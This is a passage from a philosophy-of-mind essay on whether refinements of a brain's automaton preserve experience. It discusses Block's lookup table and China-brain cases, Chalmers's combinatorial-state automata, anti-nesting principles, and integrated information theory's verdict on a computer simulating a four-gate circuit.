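A machine that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s is a small example of this. It has two states, even and odd, and starts in even. An input of 1 switches the state, an input of 0 leaves it unchanged, and the output is the new state. A table that covers up to three inputs has 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 histories, which map onto the two states as follows.

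| Inputs so far | Histories that map to even | Histories that map to odd |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | the empty history | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 00, 11 | 01, 10 |
| 3 | 000, 011, 101, 110 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

Each of the seven histories with fewer than three inputs has two possible successors, and all fourteen transitions match the parity machine's rule. For example, an input of 1 takes the table from 01 to 011 and the parity machine from odd to even.

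The derivation uses very little information about M. The same table refines every deterministic automaton that has M's input-output behavior and can reach all its states from its starting state. The minimal automaton is the coarsest of these, and every other one falls between it and the table.

A finite table eventually runs out. Here, the eight histories with three inputs have no successors, so the table follows the parity machine's rule only up to that point. Chalmers asks whether a human with a finite lifetime is any better off, and Block points out that no human could pass a conversational test lasting five hundred years. The comparison seems fair, but only for the time before the table runs out. An engineer could also connect the end of each branch to an earlier history with the parity that the next input would produce. The resulting fifteen-state machine would refine the parity machine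 indefinitely, but it would no longer keep a complete record.

If the refinement-only view is stated for automata without components, it therefore counts the table as having the brain's organization. The coarse-graining view has the same problem, because the table also implements every image of M. But the problem is more awkward for the refinement-only view, which was supposed to require more than the right behavior. For automata without components, any system with the right behavior and a complete record of its inputs meets that view's requirement.

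### An input memory and a dial

In his 1996 paper, Chalmers proved more generally that a system with an input memory and a dial implements every componentless automaton that shares its input-output dependencies. An input memory is a part of the system that enters a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. A dial is another part that can take many settings and stays wherever someone puts it. The dial provides physical states to match any automaton states that can't be reached from the starting state.

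He describes a simple machine that outputs zero whatever its input, and another that does a long calculation to determine whether its input is prime, then outputs zero either way. Adding an input memory and a dial to the simple machine makes it implement the prime tester's automaton. Similarly, if minds depended on automata of this kind, two people who behaved alike in all possible circumstances would be mentally alike, as long as each carried a video camera and a dial.

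The memory in these examples doesn't affect the output. The simple machine would output zero without it, so one might require an automaton's states to be causally relevant to what the system does. Chalmers considers this requirement but doubts that it would work, because the prime tester's calculations don't affect its outputs either. It also wouldn't exclude Block's machine, which uses its record to find each reply.

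### Separate regions for separate components

Chalmers's remedy is to use CSAs, which require a distinct physical region for each component. Block's machine seems to fail this test. Its position in the tree determines the state of every neuron in M at once, but the machine has no separate part for each neuron.

Giving each region its own copy of the input record wouldn't help. Suppose the odometer has one region for *h* and one for *u*, each with its own copy. The copies always agree in normal operation, so the two regions seem to follow the odometer's rule. But an implementation must also make the right transition from combinations that never occur in normal operation. Suppose we put the record 11 (a count of 2, so *h* = 1) in the region for *h*, and the record 1 (a count of 1, so *u* = 1) in the region for *u*. The two regions now represent a count of 3, so an input of 1 should carry and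 bring *h* to 2. Instead, the record for *h* becomes 111, which corresponds to a count of 3, so *h* is still 1.

Chalmers found a way around this, and he considers it a defect in his own account. Each region can record the previous states of all the regions as well as the input. With three regions, the state [*a*, *b*, *c*] and the input I lead to [*abc*I, *abc*I, *abc*I]. Each new record identifies the whole preceding combination of states and input, so the mapping can always assign it the value the automaton's rule requires. The system then implements the automaton without any mechanism that resembles the original.

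Each record becomes at least three times as long at every step, so after 100 steps it is at least 5 × 10^47 times as long. With *n* components, the factor is *n* at every step. Chalmers calculates that such a system for a brain would reach the edge of the universe in the time corresponding to a fraction of a second of the brain's life. He concludes that no practically possible system, and probably no physically possible one, could be a false implementation of this sort. But he thinks that even the merely possible ones lack the right causal structure, and that his definition should exclude them. Until someone amends the definition, these systems count as refinements of the brain-level automaton and its components.

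Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that occupying distinct regions is neither necessary nor sufficient for being distinct components. It isn't necessary because a computer could store different components as radio signals of different frequencies in the same place. Chalmers himself mentions virtual memory, where a component's physical location can change during a computation. These are good counterexamples, but loosening the requirement could make the lookup table qualify again. Chalmers suggests that a computer with virtual memory implements a more complex CSA, which has a suitable mathematical relation to the original one. That relation has to respect the division into parts, because if any coarse-graining of overall states were suitable, Block's machine would qualify too.

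Sprevak's argument that distinct regions aren't sufficient seems weaker. He takes neighboring regions of an ordinary object, applies Putnam's argument to each, and treats whatever happens at their borders as signals between them. He says it isn't hard to extend this to what the regions would do in other circumstances. But Chalmers's constructions either failed or grew explosively at this step, and Sprevak doesn't explain how his would avoid both. Brown (2012) makes the narrower claim, in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, that finite CSAs without inputs still have trivial implementations. This would matter for one of Chalmers's suggestions about a blind, deaf and paralyzed person, that her mind might depend on a CSA without inputs or outputs.

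### A table for each neuron

The component requirement restricts how detail can be added across components, but it restricts detail within a component much less. Suppose each region records the signals it receives from the other regions and uses its own lookup table to determine which signals to send. The component *u* of the odometer is a parity machine, so the fifteen-history table could replace it for three inputs. Another table could replace *h* by recording whether each step brought a carry. This arrangement handles the mismatched records correctly because the region for *h* responds to the signal that the region for *u* actually sends. Each record gains only one entry per step, but the tables still grow exponentially with the period they cover.

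A brain whose neurons were each replaced by a separate lookup table would therefore implement the neuron-level CSA, and Chalmers would presumably regard this as a genuine implementation. His arguments about silicon chips also seem to apply, since they don't depend on how a chip produces its response. Such a brain is less strange than Block's machine, because billions of parts still interact as the neurons did.

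But whether a system meets this requirement depends heavily on which components are chosen. If a description in terms of a few dozen brain regions were enough for experience, a few dozen lookup tables would be enough too, each storing responses to everything the rest of the brain could send it. People who reject Block's machine because it replaces processing with storage will probably object to this one for the same reason. The component requirement can explain their objection only if they have some other reason for dividing the brain more finely.

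### Natural states and uniform mechanisms

Another response is to reject the mapping from histories to states. In the example above, "even" corresponds to a collection of eight histories that may share no physical feature. One might therefore require an automaton's states to correspond to natural physical states rather than arbitrary collections. Kanai and Ma's requirement that the states be the system's own serves a similar purpose.

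Chalmers doesn't pursue this objection because he sees no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would support it. If the distinction depended on our interests, so would whether something has a mind. Sprevak adds that legitimate physical states often correspond to scattered collections of microscopic states. For example, the electrical states that matter in a computer involve different signals in different components.

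The relevant difference between a brain and the table seems to be that in a brain the same neurons process whatever comes next, while the table has a separate set of stored replies for each branch. Whether different histories ever lead to the same physical state may not distinguish the two. In an ordinary parity machine, the histories 01 and 10 can leave the device in the same state, whereas in the table they lead to branches that never meet. But brains also retain traces of their past, and Chalmers accepts, at least for the sake of argument, Putnam's principle that ordinary physical systems never return to exactly the same total state. So the branches of a brain's history may never meet either, if we describe the brain finely enough.

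This is close to the "uniformity" clause that Chalmers tentatively suggests for excluding the exploding systems. The clause would require a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition of the automaton. In the parity table, the transition from odd to even corresponds to three different steps: from 1 to 11, from 01 to 011 and from 10 to 101. If these count as different mechanisms, the table fails the test. But they are also instances of one operation, which adds the latest input to the record and moves to the next branch. A computer with virtual memory likewise performs the same operation at different addresses. The clause needs a criterion for when two mechanisms are the same, one that excludes the table and includes the computer, and Chalmers says it isn't obvious how to spell the clause out. The idea reflects a real difference between reusing machinery and storing duplicates, but for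 now it mostly restates the judgment that the table shouldn't count.

With the clause added, the proof that any system implementing an automaton implements all of its images would also no longer hold. Merging states can combine several transitions of the finer automaton into one transition of the coarser one. If each finer transition has a uniform mechanism but those mechanisms differ, the system would implement the finer automaton but not the coarser one. Refinement would then no longer be guaranteed to preserve experience, as with Kanai and Ma's criterion.

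### Accepting that the table is conscious

One could accept the result. Chalmers finds it troubling that even an infinite lookup table could be as conscious as a person, but he mentions that one could accept this kind of result for the exploding systems. They are so large that perhaps they really do contain every computation, as Borges's imaginary Library of Babel contains every possible book. He also notes that whether they would contain minds depends on the kind of sufficiency at issue. If the right organization produces a mind only by the laws of nature, we can't infer whether such a system would have a mind from the fact that it is logically possible.

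A reader's comment titled *Otherwise even a GLUT would be conscious, right?* argues more directly for conscious tables. It assumes that a Turing machine could simulate the universe, points out that the machine's rule is itself a small lookup table, and asks how a table's size could make the difference between being conscious and not. But a Turing machine consults its table repeatedly, and each result affects what it looks up later. Block's machine needs only one lookup per reply because it stores the results of all the intermediate work in advance. The comment considers the Turing machine's extra structure very minimal but allows that it might be what consciousness requires, which seems the better conclusion for a functionalist to draw.

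The blog post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious* (julianrdcosta, 2026) claims that even a civilization with the resources of a galaxy could not build a true lookup table of the required size, and that any realizable implementation of one would have to be conscious. Even if this is right, it leaves open whether a true table would be conscious. It also doesn't help determine which features of an organization matter, since small tables such as the parity table are easy to build and raise the same question about what they implement.

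People who accept conscious tables must also say which experiences a table has. Block describes Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds process information differently. If a human and a Martian would give the same outputs to every sequence of inputs, a single table would refine both automata. Someone who thinks each automaton is sufficient for a different experience must then say that the table has both experiences, along with those of any other automaton with the same behavior. Chalmers's proposal to assign minds to system-automaton pairs makes this coherent, but it implies that one table has a great many minds. A behaviorist could say that the human, the Martian and the table all have the same experience, but anyone who adopted the refinement-only view because they thought the human and the Martian might differ can't say this.

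## A nation organised like a brain

The lookup table adds detail to an automaton by storing records. Another way to add detail is to build the automaton from parts far more complicated than their jobs require. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), three years before he described the table, Block imagined a system whose parts are people.

### One person for each line of the table

Block starts with a body that looks human but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, buttons control the motor nerves, and a card on the wall shows a letter for the current state. A crowd of little men runs the body, each responsible for one combination of state and input. If the card shows G and the lamp for input 17 comes on, the man responsible for that combination presses output button 191 and changes the card to M. The six-state counter would need twelve such men,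 one for each line of its rule.

In a larger version, the government of China gives these jobs to a billion citizens for an hour. Two-way radios connect them to the artificial body, and satellites display the current state where everyone can see it. If the table adequately describes some person, the nation implements the same table as that person. Block argues that an hour is long enough because implementation depends on what the system would do, not only on what it does in that time. The functionalists he criticizes must then say that the nation has the person's experiences, but he doubts that it has any.

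The citizens also have moods and memories that the table leaves out. A description that included them would refine the table only if nothing in the citizens' lives, such as a flood of the Yangtze, kept them from doing their jobs. Block compares such a flood to a bomb in a computer, which would stop the machine from running its program but wouldn't be evidence that the program had never run.

Paul and Patricia Churchland objected that a nation is much too small. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports their claim that representing a mind's complexity adequately would take at least 10^30,000,000 homunculi. A system of 100 million on-off elements has about that many joint states, and a table of this kind grows so quickly because it needs separate lines for each one. Nobody can picture that many homunculi, so it is unclear what our intuitions about a nation show.

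### One person for each neuron

A combinatorial-state automaton has a rule for each component, so citizens could stand in for neurons instead of lines in a table. A brain has about 10^11 neurons, so each of Block's billion citizens would have to simulate about a hundred of them and keep a separate record for each. All the citizens would work at every step, passing signals to one another as the neurons did.

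This changes what the example tests. The brain and Block's original nation both refine the table, but the original nation has no parts that correspond to neurons. Someone who doubts that the original nation is conscious can say that the table was too coarse to be sufficient for experience. Refinement could still always preserve experience, because the argument for that claim starts from an automaton that is sufficient for experience.

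The nation of neurons is a better test, because it implements the neuron-level automaton. In a note, Block considers a similar case, in which a billion little men each simulate one neuron, and remarks that intuition "seems to founder" on it. Such a system would share our psychological mechanisms, but it would share our neurological ones only in a very abstract sense. So he is much less sure about the version that would count against refinement.

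Chalmers's replacement arguments also apply to this version, with radio links to citizens in place of chips. But replacing neurons one at a time doesn't produce the original nation, because no line of the table does the work of a single neuron.

### Whether neurons are any less surprising

Chalmers replies to Block that it seems just as counterintuitive for 10^11 neurons to give rise to consciousness, and yet they do. Block had anticipated this reply. He grants that, by intuition alone, a brain is no more likely to have experiences than a group of little men. But we know that we have brains and experiences, and this outweighs any doubt about brains. We have no such knowledge about the nation. Its designers also built it to mimic a person, and Block thinks this explains its screams better than pain does.

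Block seems right that the nation's behavior is poor evidence of pain. But knowing that brains are conscious doesn't tell us which of their properties makes them so, and functionalists think it is one that a suitably organized nation would share. Block's reply therefore shows that we lack direct evidence of experience in the nation, but not that the nation has no experience. Chalmers regards the clash of intuitions as a stand-off and relies on the replacement arguments to resolve it.

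### The citizens' own minds

People may resist the idea of a conscious nation partly because they think none of its citizens would feel its pain. Chalmers addresses a similar worry about the single demon who ends up running a simulation of a whole brain. He calls the demon "a kind of causal facilitator" and attributes the experiences to the system as a whole. He argues that even if the demon memorized the records and did all the work in its head, it would not share those experiences, just as it would not share those of an ant that crawled into its skull. The two computational systems would occupy the same space but have distinct minds.

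By the same reasoning, the citizens' ignorance of the nation's pain is no evidence that the nation feels none. A citizen's mind depends on an automaton in his head, and the nation's automaton merges most of that automaton's states. For example, whether he is thinking about lunch or his mother makes no difference to the neurons he looks after. On Chalmers's account, including the detail of the citizens' minds adds further subjects but leaves the nation's own experience unchanged.

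The comparison with the ant is less convincing for a demon that has memorized everything. The ant's nervous system works independently of the demon's, but the simulated neurons now exist only as states of the demon's memory, so the same physical events belong to both systems. There may still be two subjects, but the ant comparison doesn't show that there are.

### Putnam's clause

In *The nature of mental states* (1975, first published in 1967), Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. On his hypothesis, every organism that can feel pain has a certain kind of "Description", which roughly means that it implements a suitable automaton, possibly a probabilistic one. He added that no such organism "possesses a decomposition into parts which separately possess Descriptions" of that kind. He included this condition to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing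 that feels pain.

If the clause is correct, refinement doesn't always preserve experience. Suppose a system with simple parts implements an automaton M and feels pain, and we then replace the parts with people who do the same jobs. The new system still implements M, but its parts have the organization that the clause prohibits, so the whole feels nothing. Implementing M doesn't guarantee that a system satisfies the clause, because the clause depends on details that M leaves out.

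Block notes that the clause is hard to word. A version that prohibits only systems whose parts *all* have the relevant organization doesn't exclude the nation, because its artificial body and sense organs aren't sentient. A version that prohibits systems with *any* such part implies that pregnant women can't feel pain. Block therefore tries a version that prohibits parts that have this kind of organization and also play a crucial role in giving the whole system its organization. Taken literally, even this seems to exclude everyone, because if inputs and outputs are nerve impulses, as Block assumes, a person's brain has the right organization and certainly plays a crucial role. A defender could reply that the person and her brain count as one subject, but would then need a criterion for counting subjects.

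Block has a related worry about the brain's two hemispheres. He thinks observations of patients who have lost a hemisphere, or had the two surgically disconnected, suggest that each hemisphere has the functional organization of a sentient being. If so, the clause would imply that only people who have lost a hemisphere can feel pain.

### Bodies made of inhabited particles

His main counterexample takes place in a distant region of the universe, where matter is infinitely divisible and some intelligent creatures are smaller than our elementary particles. These creatures discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships about the size of electrons, protons and other particles, and fly them so that the ships behave just as the particles do. The ships form substances with the chemistry of carbon and oxygen.

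A traveler who knows nothing about this sets up a colony there. She breathes the air and eats plants grown from the new matter. Bodies constantly exchange molecules with their surroundings, so after a few years she is made mostly of tiny ships with crews.

Block thinks she can still feel pain and think as well as before. Her synapses work by the same electrochemical mechanisms, and as far as we know, changes that don't affect those mechanisms don't affect the mind. But the crews have minds of their own, and her body is organized as it is only because of how they fly. So even the reworded clause implies that she can no longer feel pain, which Block thinks is wrong.

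The inhabited body refines the automaton that describes her at the level of molecules, and so also the one at the level of neurons. If Block is right about her, a system can be conscious even if its parts have minds. This also casts doubt on the natural explanation that we hesitate to call the nation conscious because its parts have too much mental life. Block suggests that we hesitate because the nation lacks our neurophysiology and perhaps our psychology. If so, the problem is missing structure between the table and the citizens, and adding more detail inside the citizens would be harmless.

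His verdict about the traveler is itself an intuition. He acknowledges that the gradual change, and telling the story about "you", could mislead, so he offers a variant in which your spouse has been made of inhabited matter since birth. The fading argument gives the example some further support, because a traveler whose pains faded as the ships replaced her original particles would be in Joe's position.

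Block concedes that one could probably reword the clause to exclude the nation and allow the traveler, but he calls this "a most ad hoc maneuver". The fading argument would also apply to a clause that prohibited minds only in neuron-sized parts, since citizens can replace neurons one at a time.

### The United States and its citizens

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, considers a country as it already is, whereas Block's nation has to imitate a person. He argues that materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens who behave much like us but have a very different physiology are too. He thinks the United States has the features that materialists usually look for, including self-monitoring, complex information processing and sophisticated goal-directed behavior. The country doesn't implement any person's brain-level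 automaton, so his argument bears on whether a system is conscious at all, not on whether it has the same experience as a brain.

In a 2015 blog post, *Kammerer's New Anti-Nesting Principle*, Schwitzgebel describes two ways to resist this conclusion. One could find a structural feature that individuals have and groups lack, or adopt an anti-nesting principle, which says that conscious beings can't have conscious parts. Putnam's clause is one such principle, and integrated information theory has a rule with the same effect.

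Schwitzgebel finds such principles arbitrary and offers a counterexample. His "Antarean antheads" look like woolly mammoths and act much like humans, but think about ten times more slowly. Their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. He is inclined to think an anthead is conscious, and that it would remain so if the insects were conscious too. He also uses a case of Block's in which a tiny conscious organism enters someone's brain and takes over a neuron's job. Under a strict anti-nesting principle, this one organism would make the person unconscious without changing their behavior.

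### A principle about what the parts have in mind

François Kammerer (2015), in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious*, proposes a more limited principle. Suppose that a whole has an organization that would normally give it some conscious state. On Kammerer's principle, it lacks that state if two conditions hold:

- (A) some part plays a role that requires it to have conscious states representing the whole;
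- (B) if no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organization sufficient for the state.

Kammerer argues that the United States meets both conditions. Its citizens have conscious thoughts about what the country is and what it should do, and without such thoughts it would lose the complexity that made it a candidate for consciousness. The insects in an anthead don't need any conception of the anthead. An organism that takes over a neuron's job might know whose brain it is in, but an ordinary neuron could do the same job, so the person stays conscious.

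The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. If clever organisms in someone's brain made her talk about a theorem too complex for any human to understand, she would have no conscious thoughts about the theorem, but she would keep her ordinary experiences.

By this standard, the nation of neurons should keep its experience. A neuron can do each citizen's job without representing anything about the whole, so the job doesn't require consciousness. The same applies to any system that has a part for each neuron and implements the neuron-level automaton, even if its parts have rich inner lives. Kammerer's principle therefore seems to let refinement preserve consciousness in the cases where Putnam's clause would rule it out. It doesn't exclude Block's original nation either, since a simple relay could handle a single line of the table.

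This depends on what it means for a role to "require" a conscious state. Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious*, imagines Leo, a member of a conscious group, who manages video feeds from part of the Tonga Trench. On Monday Leo doesn't know that the group is conscious. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as before. On Wednesday he is depressed and keeps working only because he doesn't want the group to lose sight of the trench. By Thursday he feels better and no longer needs this motive. If motives count as requirements, the group loses this part of its vision on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday, although Leo processes the feeds in the same way all week. The mind run by Block's citizens could lose and regain conscious states in the same way if some of them kept working only for its sake.

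A stricter reading avoids this, but the principle may then exclude nothing. Schwitzgebel imagines replacing the citizens of the United States with "people" who function identically but are made up of smaller people who consciously represent them. By Kammerer's own principle, these replacements could lack consciousness, so no citizen's role would strictly require consciousness. Schwitzgebel doesn't see where Kammerer could draw the line between the two readings. He expects that any theory on which experience can vary while the higher-level organization stays fixed will face some version of the fading or flickering cases.

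### Whether the principle is a patch

Kammerer offers a general reason for his principle. We ascribe consciousness to an entity partly to explain its behavior, and we should prefer simpler explanations. If the mental states of other subjects already explain a group's behavior and organization, we shouldn't ascribe consciousness to the group as well. For example, when a car has a driver, the driver's mind explains where the car goes.

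Schwitzgebel objects that this reasoning could also count against things we still believe in. Cells might explain everything a person does, and particles might explain how a baseball breaks a window, but we still believe in people's minds and in baseballs. If the rule applies only when the lower-level explanation is mental, that restriction needs a separate justification. The group explanation is also sometimes simpler. An army may land at a certain place because that place offers the clearest path to the capital, and an account of every soldier's motives would be far more complicated.

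Kammerer's reason also doesn't fully support his principle, because the reason is about when we have evidence of a mind, while the principle is about when a mind is absent. If citizens following instructions explain everything the nation of neurons does, its screams are weak evidence that it is in pain. But a functionalist would ascribe pain to it because of its organization, and explaining how the citizens maintain that organization doesn't show that the organization is insufficient for pain. Schwitzgebel says he hasn't encountered a better defense of an anti-nesting principle than Kammerer's, though he also calls the literature sparse. For now, the main support for such principles seems to be that they exclude the groups people already want to exclude.

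## A small circuit and the computer that simulates it

Integrated information theory (IIT) also rules out conscious systems inside other conscious systems. Unlike Putnam's clause, IIT's rule is part of a general account of which parts of a system count and at which grain, which makes IIT the most developed version of the single-grain view. Its proponents have applied it to a circuit of four logic gates and to a computer that simulates the circuit perfectly. They conclude that the circuit is a single conscious entity, though a tiny one, and that the computer is not.

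### Cause-effect power and the exclusion rule

The theory starts from properties that its proponents find in every experience, such as unity and definite limits, and looks for matching properties in physical systems. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes a system as a set of on-off units with a table of the probabilities of moving from each overall state to every other. An experimenter could in principle fill in the table by putting the system into each state and recording what happens next. Such a system is close to a CSA without inputs, except that its transitions may be random.

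A system has cause-effect power over itself if its current state depends on its earlier states and affects its later ones. To measure how far the system has this power as a whole, we divide its units into parts in different ways and cut the influence of one part on another. The cut that reduces this power least determines the system's integrated information, φs. If some cut makes no difference, φs is zero and, under the theory, the system is only a collection of smaller things.

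Many overlapping sets of neurons in a brain will have some integrated information, and so might the same tissue described as molecules or as clusters of neurons. Under the exclusion rule, only the overlapping candidate with the highest φs, called a complex, is conscious. The rule applies to the size of the units and the length of the time step as well as to the system's boundary. The search is then repeated among the remaining units, so a system can break up into several complexes that don't overlap. If a citizen's brain is more integrated than the radio network of Block's nation, as seems likely, the nation has no experience. Block's traveler could also lose her experience if the brains of the tiny crews were more integrated than her own.

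In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) base exclusion on the definite limits of experience. For example, a person's visual field includes its left and right sides but doesn't extend behind the head. But this doesn't obviously show that a smaller or larger overlapping system has no experience, since each could have its own experience with definite limits. The theory fills this gap with the principle that, among competing entities, "what exists is what exists the most". This is a substantial metaphysical claim that introspection doesn't seem to support.

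Within a complex, subsets of units have their own causes and effects, which can overlap. IIT identifies the quality of an experience with the structure that these causes, effects and overlaps form, and the amount of consciousness with Φ, the sum of their contributions. Two systems therefore have the same experience only if their complexes have the same cause-effect structure.

### Two circuits for one counter

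The two circuits below are four-state counters. Each has two on-off units and advances at every step. The first is a small odometer with units *h* and *u*, and the second uses a different code, with units *a* and *b*.

| Count | First circuit (*h*, *u*) | Second circuit (*a*, *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

In the first circuit, *h* never affects *u*, so cutting its influence on *u* changes nothing, and φs is zero. In the second circuit, *a* takes *b*'s previous value, and *b* takes the opposite of *a*'s previous value. Each unit depends on the other, so a cut in either direction makes a difference. Under IIT, the second pair is therefore a complex and the first is two separate things, although both circuits count in the same way.

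*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) gives a similar example with three coin counters. Each has three on-off units and eight states, and all three have the same input-output function. In one, influence runs only from one unit to the other two, so its φs is zero and it breaks up into two small complexes. φs is also zero for any other system in which influence runs only forward, but such a system can reproduce the input-output behavior of any discrete system with feedback. The paper concludes that an unconscious system could do anything a conscious one does.

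None of this counts against refinement yet, because the two four-state counters are different CSAs, and someone who accepts Chalmers's component requirement already distinguishes them. The computer that simulates the four gates is a harder case because it has a separate register for each gate.

### Simulating four gates with 117

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, compare basic stored-program computers with the systems those computers simulate. In their example, a 117-unit computer simulates a circuit of four units called P, Q, R and S.

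Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state. The program holds the target's transition table, which covers sixteen overall states. A multiplexer, which selects among several signals, uses the current state and the program to find the next state. Buffers hold the result until the clock lets the data registers change. The computer takes eight updates to simulate each transition of the target, and the data registers stay constant in the meantime. If we read them once every eight updates, they go through the same sequence of states as P, Q, R and S.

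At the finest grain, the four gates form a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6. The result is much the same whichever state the computer is in. Tononi and colleagues mention the memory registers and the clock as examples of parts that are integrated on their own, and call the whole computer an aggregate of "dust".

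Under exclusion, the theory may select a coarser description of the computer over the finest-grained one, and engineers usually describe computers in terms of registers and processing units. Marshall and colleagues say that the mismatch remains at coarser grains, because the units that the theory picks out in the computer don't correspond to the functions of the simulated gates, and because bottlenecks in the computer's architecture prevent any highly integrated complex from forming.

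The researchers also replaced the target with a circuit that follows Rule 110, in which each unit's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbors. The new target had a very different cause-effect structure, but the computer's complexes stayed small and simple. Their structure therefore seems to depend on how the computer is built and hardly at all on what it simulates.

In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch already suspected that a computer simulating a brain would break up into many small complexes, because its elements have few inputs and outputs. They also suspected that these complexes would exist at the very fast timescale of the computer's clock rather than the slower timescale of the simulated neurons.

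### What lies between the registers

By Chalmers's definition, the computer seems to implement the target's automaton, including its division into parts. The four registers are distinct regions, and when the program is loaded and the clock is at the start of its cycle, any combination of register values leads to the right combination eight updates later. The computer also has many states that the target lacks, so it implements a refinement of the target's automaton.

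If IIT is correct, this refinement doesn't preserve experience. The theory denies that implementing the target's automaton is sufficient for the target's experience.

The two accounts treat the machinery between the registers differently. P′ affects Q′ only through the multiplexer and the buffers. Chalmers can leave these out as long as the registers depend on one another reliably, just as one can leave out a relay and lengthen the time step. IIT treats everything outside a candidate set as fixed in its current state. If the set contains only the four registers, the multiplexer is fixed, so P′ can't affect Q′ and the set isn't integrated. A coarser unit could include some machinery along with a register, but all four registers share one program and one multiplexer, which presumably can't belong to four separate units at once.

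This has some intuitive appeal, because four gates that act on one another directly seem different from four records that a central mechanism updates. But a functionalist can reasonably ask why the route from one part to another should matter if every dependence between the parts is preserved. IIT's answer rests on its postulates, and someone who doubts that those postulates follow from the nature of experience has little reason to accept that answer.

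Extending the result from 117 units to a simulated brain is also a large step. Even 117 units have about 1.7 × 10^35 subsets, and the analysis was feasible only because the computer's bottlenecks allowed shortcuts. Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer with the same architecture would break up in the same way, however complex its program. Findlay and colleagues are more cautious in their abstract, where they say that a computer could simulate our behavior without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

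The result doesn't apply to all hardware. Neuromorphic chips, whose layout is closer to that of neurons, don't have the same bottlenecks, so they might be highly integrated. The lack of bottlenecks also makes their φs much harder to calculate. IIT doesn't rule out consciousness in silicon. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are.

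### When a coarser description has more causal power

Neurons are made of molecules, so IIT needs some way for a coarse description of a system to have more causal power than a finer one. The survey *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* credits Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence as the first quantitative account of how this can happen.

His measure, effective information, is how much knowing a system's current state reduces uncertainty about its next state when the system is set to each of its states equally often. For the six-state counter with an input of 1 at every step, it is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, because each state has a single successor and no two states share one. Keeping only the remainder after division by 3 gives 1.58 bits. Merging neighbors, which failed the closure test, gives only 0.58 bits because the current block doesn't determine the next. The finest description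 of the counter therefore has the most effective information.

Now consider a system with eight states. From any of the first seven, it moves at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it always returns to the eighth. If we set all eight equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of them, which is an uncertainty of 3 bits. Once we know the current state, an uncertainty of log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits, remains in seven cases out of eight, and none remains in the other. The effective information is

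3 − (7/8) × log₂ 7 ≈ 0.54 bits.

If we merge the first seven states, we get two states, each of which always leads back to itself. This is a proper coarse-graining, and its effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has nearly twice as much causal power by this measure as the finer one.

The increase comes entirely from how often we set each state. At the coarse level we set the merged state half the time, but at the fine level we set one of its seven members seven times out of eight. If we kept the fine-level proportions after merging, the coarse description would also have 0.54 bits. People who think each description should set its own states equally often will accept the increase as real, but those who think causal power shouldn't depend on an experimenter's choice of settings could regard it as an artifact. *Consilience in Causation* finds causal emergence with other measures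 of causation too, but this doesn't determine which measure matters for experience.

Effective information doesn't measure whether a system is integrated, so Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, added IIT's further requirements. They found that coarse descriptions can still score higher than finer ones. Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi (2018), in *Black-boxing and cause-effect power*, studied "black boxes", which group one or more elements over one or more updates and are described only by their inputs and outputs. Black boxes can share more inputs and outputs with one another than their elements do, which can give a system of black boxes a higher Φ.

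Most ways of merging don't help. *Quantifying emergent complexity* gives the example of grouping a computer's logic gates at random, which would describe its causal workings badly. A good coarse description also needn't be exactly closed. *Consilience in Causation* requires only that it preserve the system's dynamics as far as possible, so the best description of a brain might not strictly be an image of the neuron-level automaton.

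If the winning description of a brain has neurons as its units, an IIT analysis can leave out much of what happens inside them. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues predict that the winning grain will match the spatial and temporal resolution of conscious perception, which perception experiments could test. But they also require each coarse unit to have integrated cause-effect power of its own, so a silicon neuron that was a tiny clocked computer might not qualify, even if it responded to every input as the original did. If the detail inside the neurons were too well integrated, the maximum of integrated information might move to a finer grain, which could also end the person's experience.

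Within IIT, causal emergence does not favor the coarse-graining view. Even if a brain's experience depends on a coarse description, another system that implements the same description may not share the experience, because integrated information must also be at its maximum under that description in the second system. The computer doesn't meet this condition, because its registers follow the target's states but are not the units of any large complex.

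### Two tollbooths

If two circuits with the same states and transitions, such as the two four-state counters, can differ in experience, it is unclear how anyone could find out. Jake Hanson and Sara Walker pursued this question in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) by designing two digital circuits that operate the same electronic tollbooth.

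They assigned a string of bits to each functional state, worked out how each bit has to change, and simplified the resulting logic into ordinary gates. Different assignments lead to different wiring, as with the two codes for the counter. One of their circuits has feedback and the other doesn't. Both use three bits, and their internal states match one to one, so a difference in memory can't explain a difference in experience. Yet according to IIT, only the circuit with feedback can be conscious as a whole.

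Hanson and Walker argue that IIT is therefore falsified at one level of description and unfalsifiable at another. If we infer a system's experience from its automaton without components, we must infer the same experience for both circuits, which contradicts IIT. If we infer it from the CSA instead, we rely on the bits and their connections, the same things IIT's prediction depends on. The inference then can't conflict with the prediction, so it can't test the theory.

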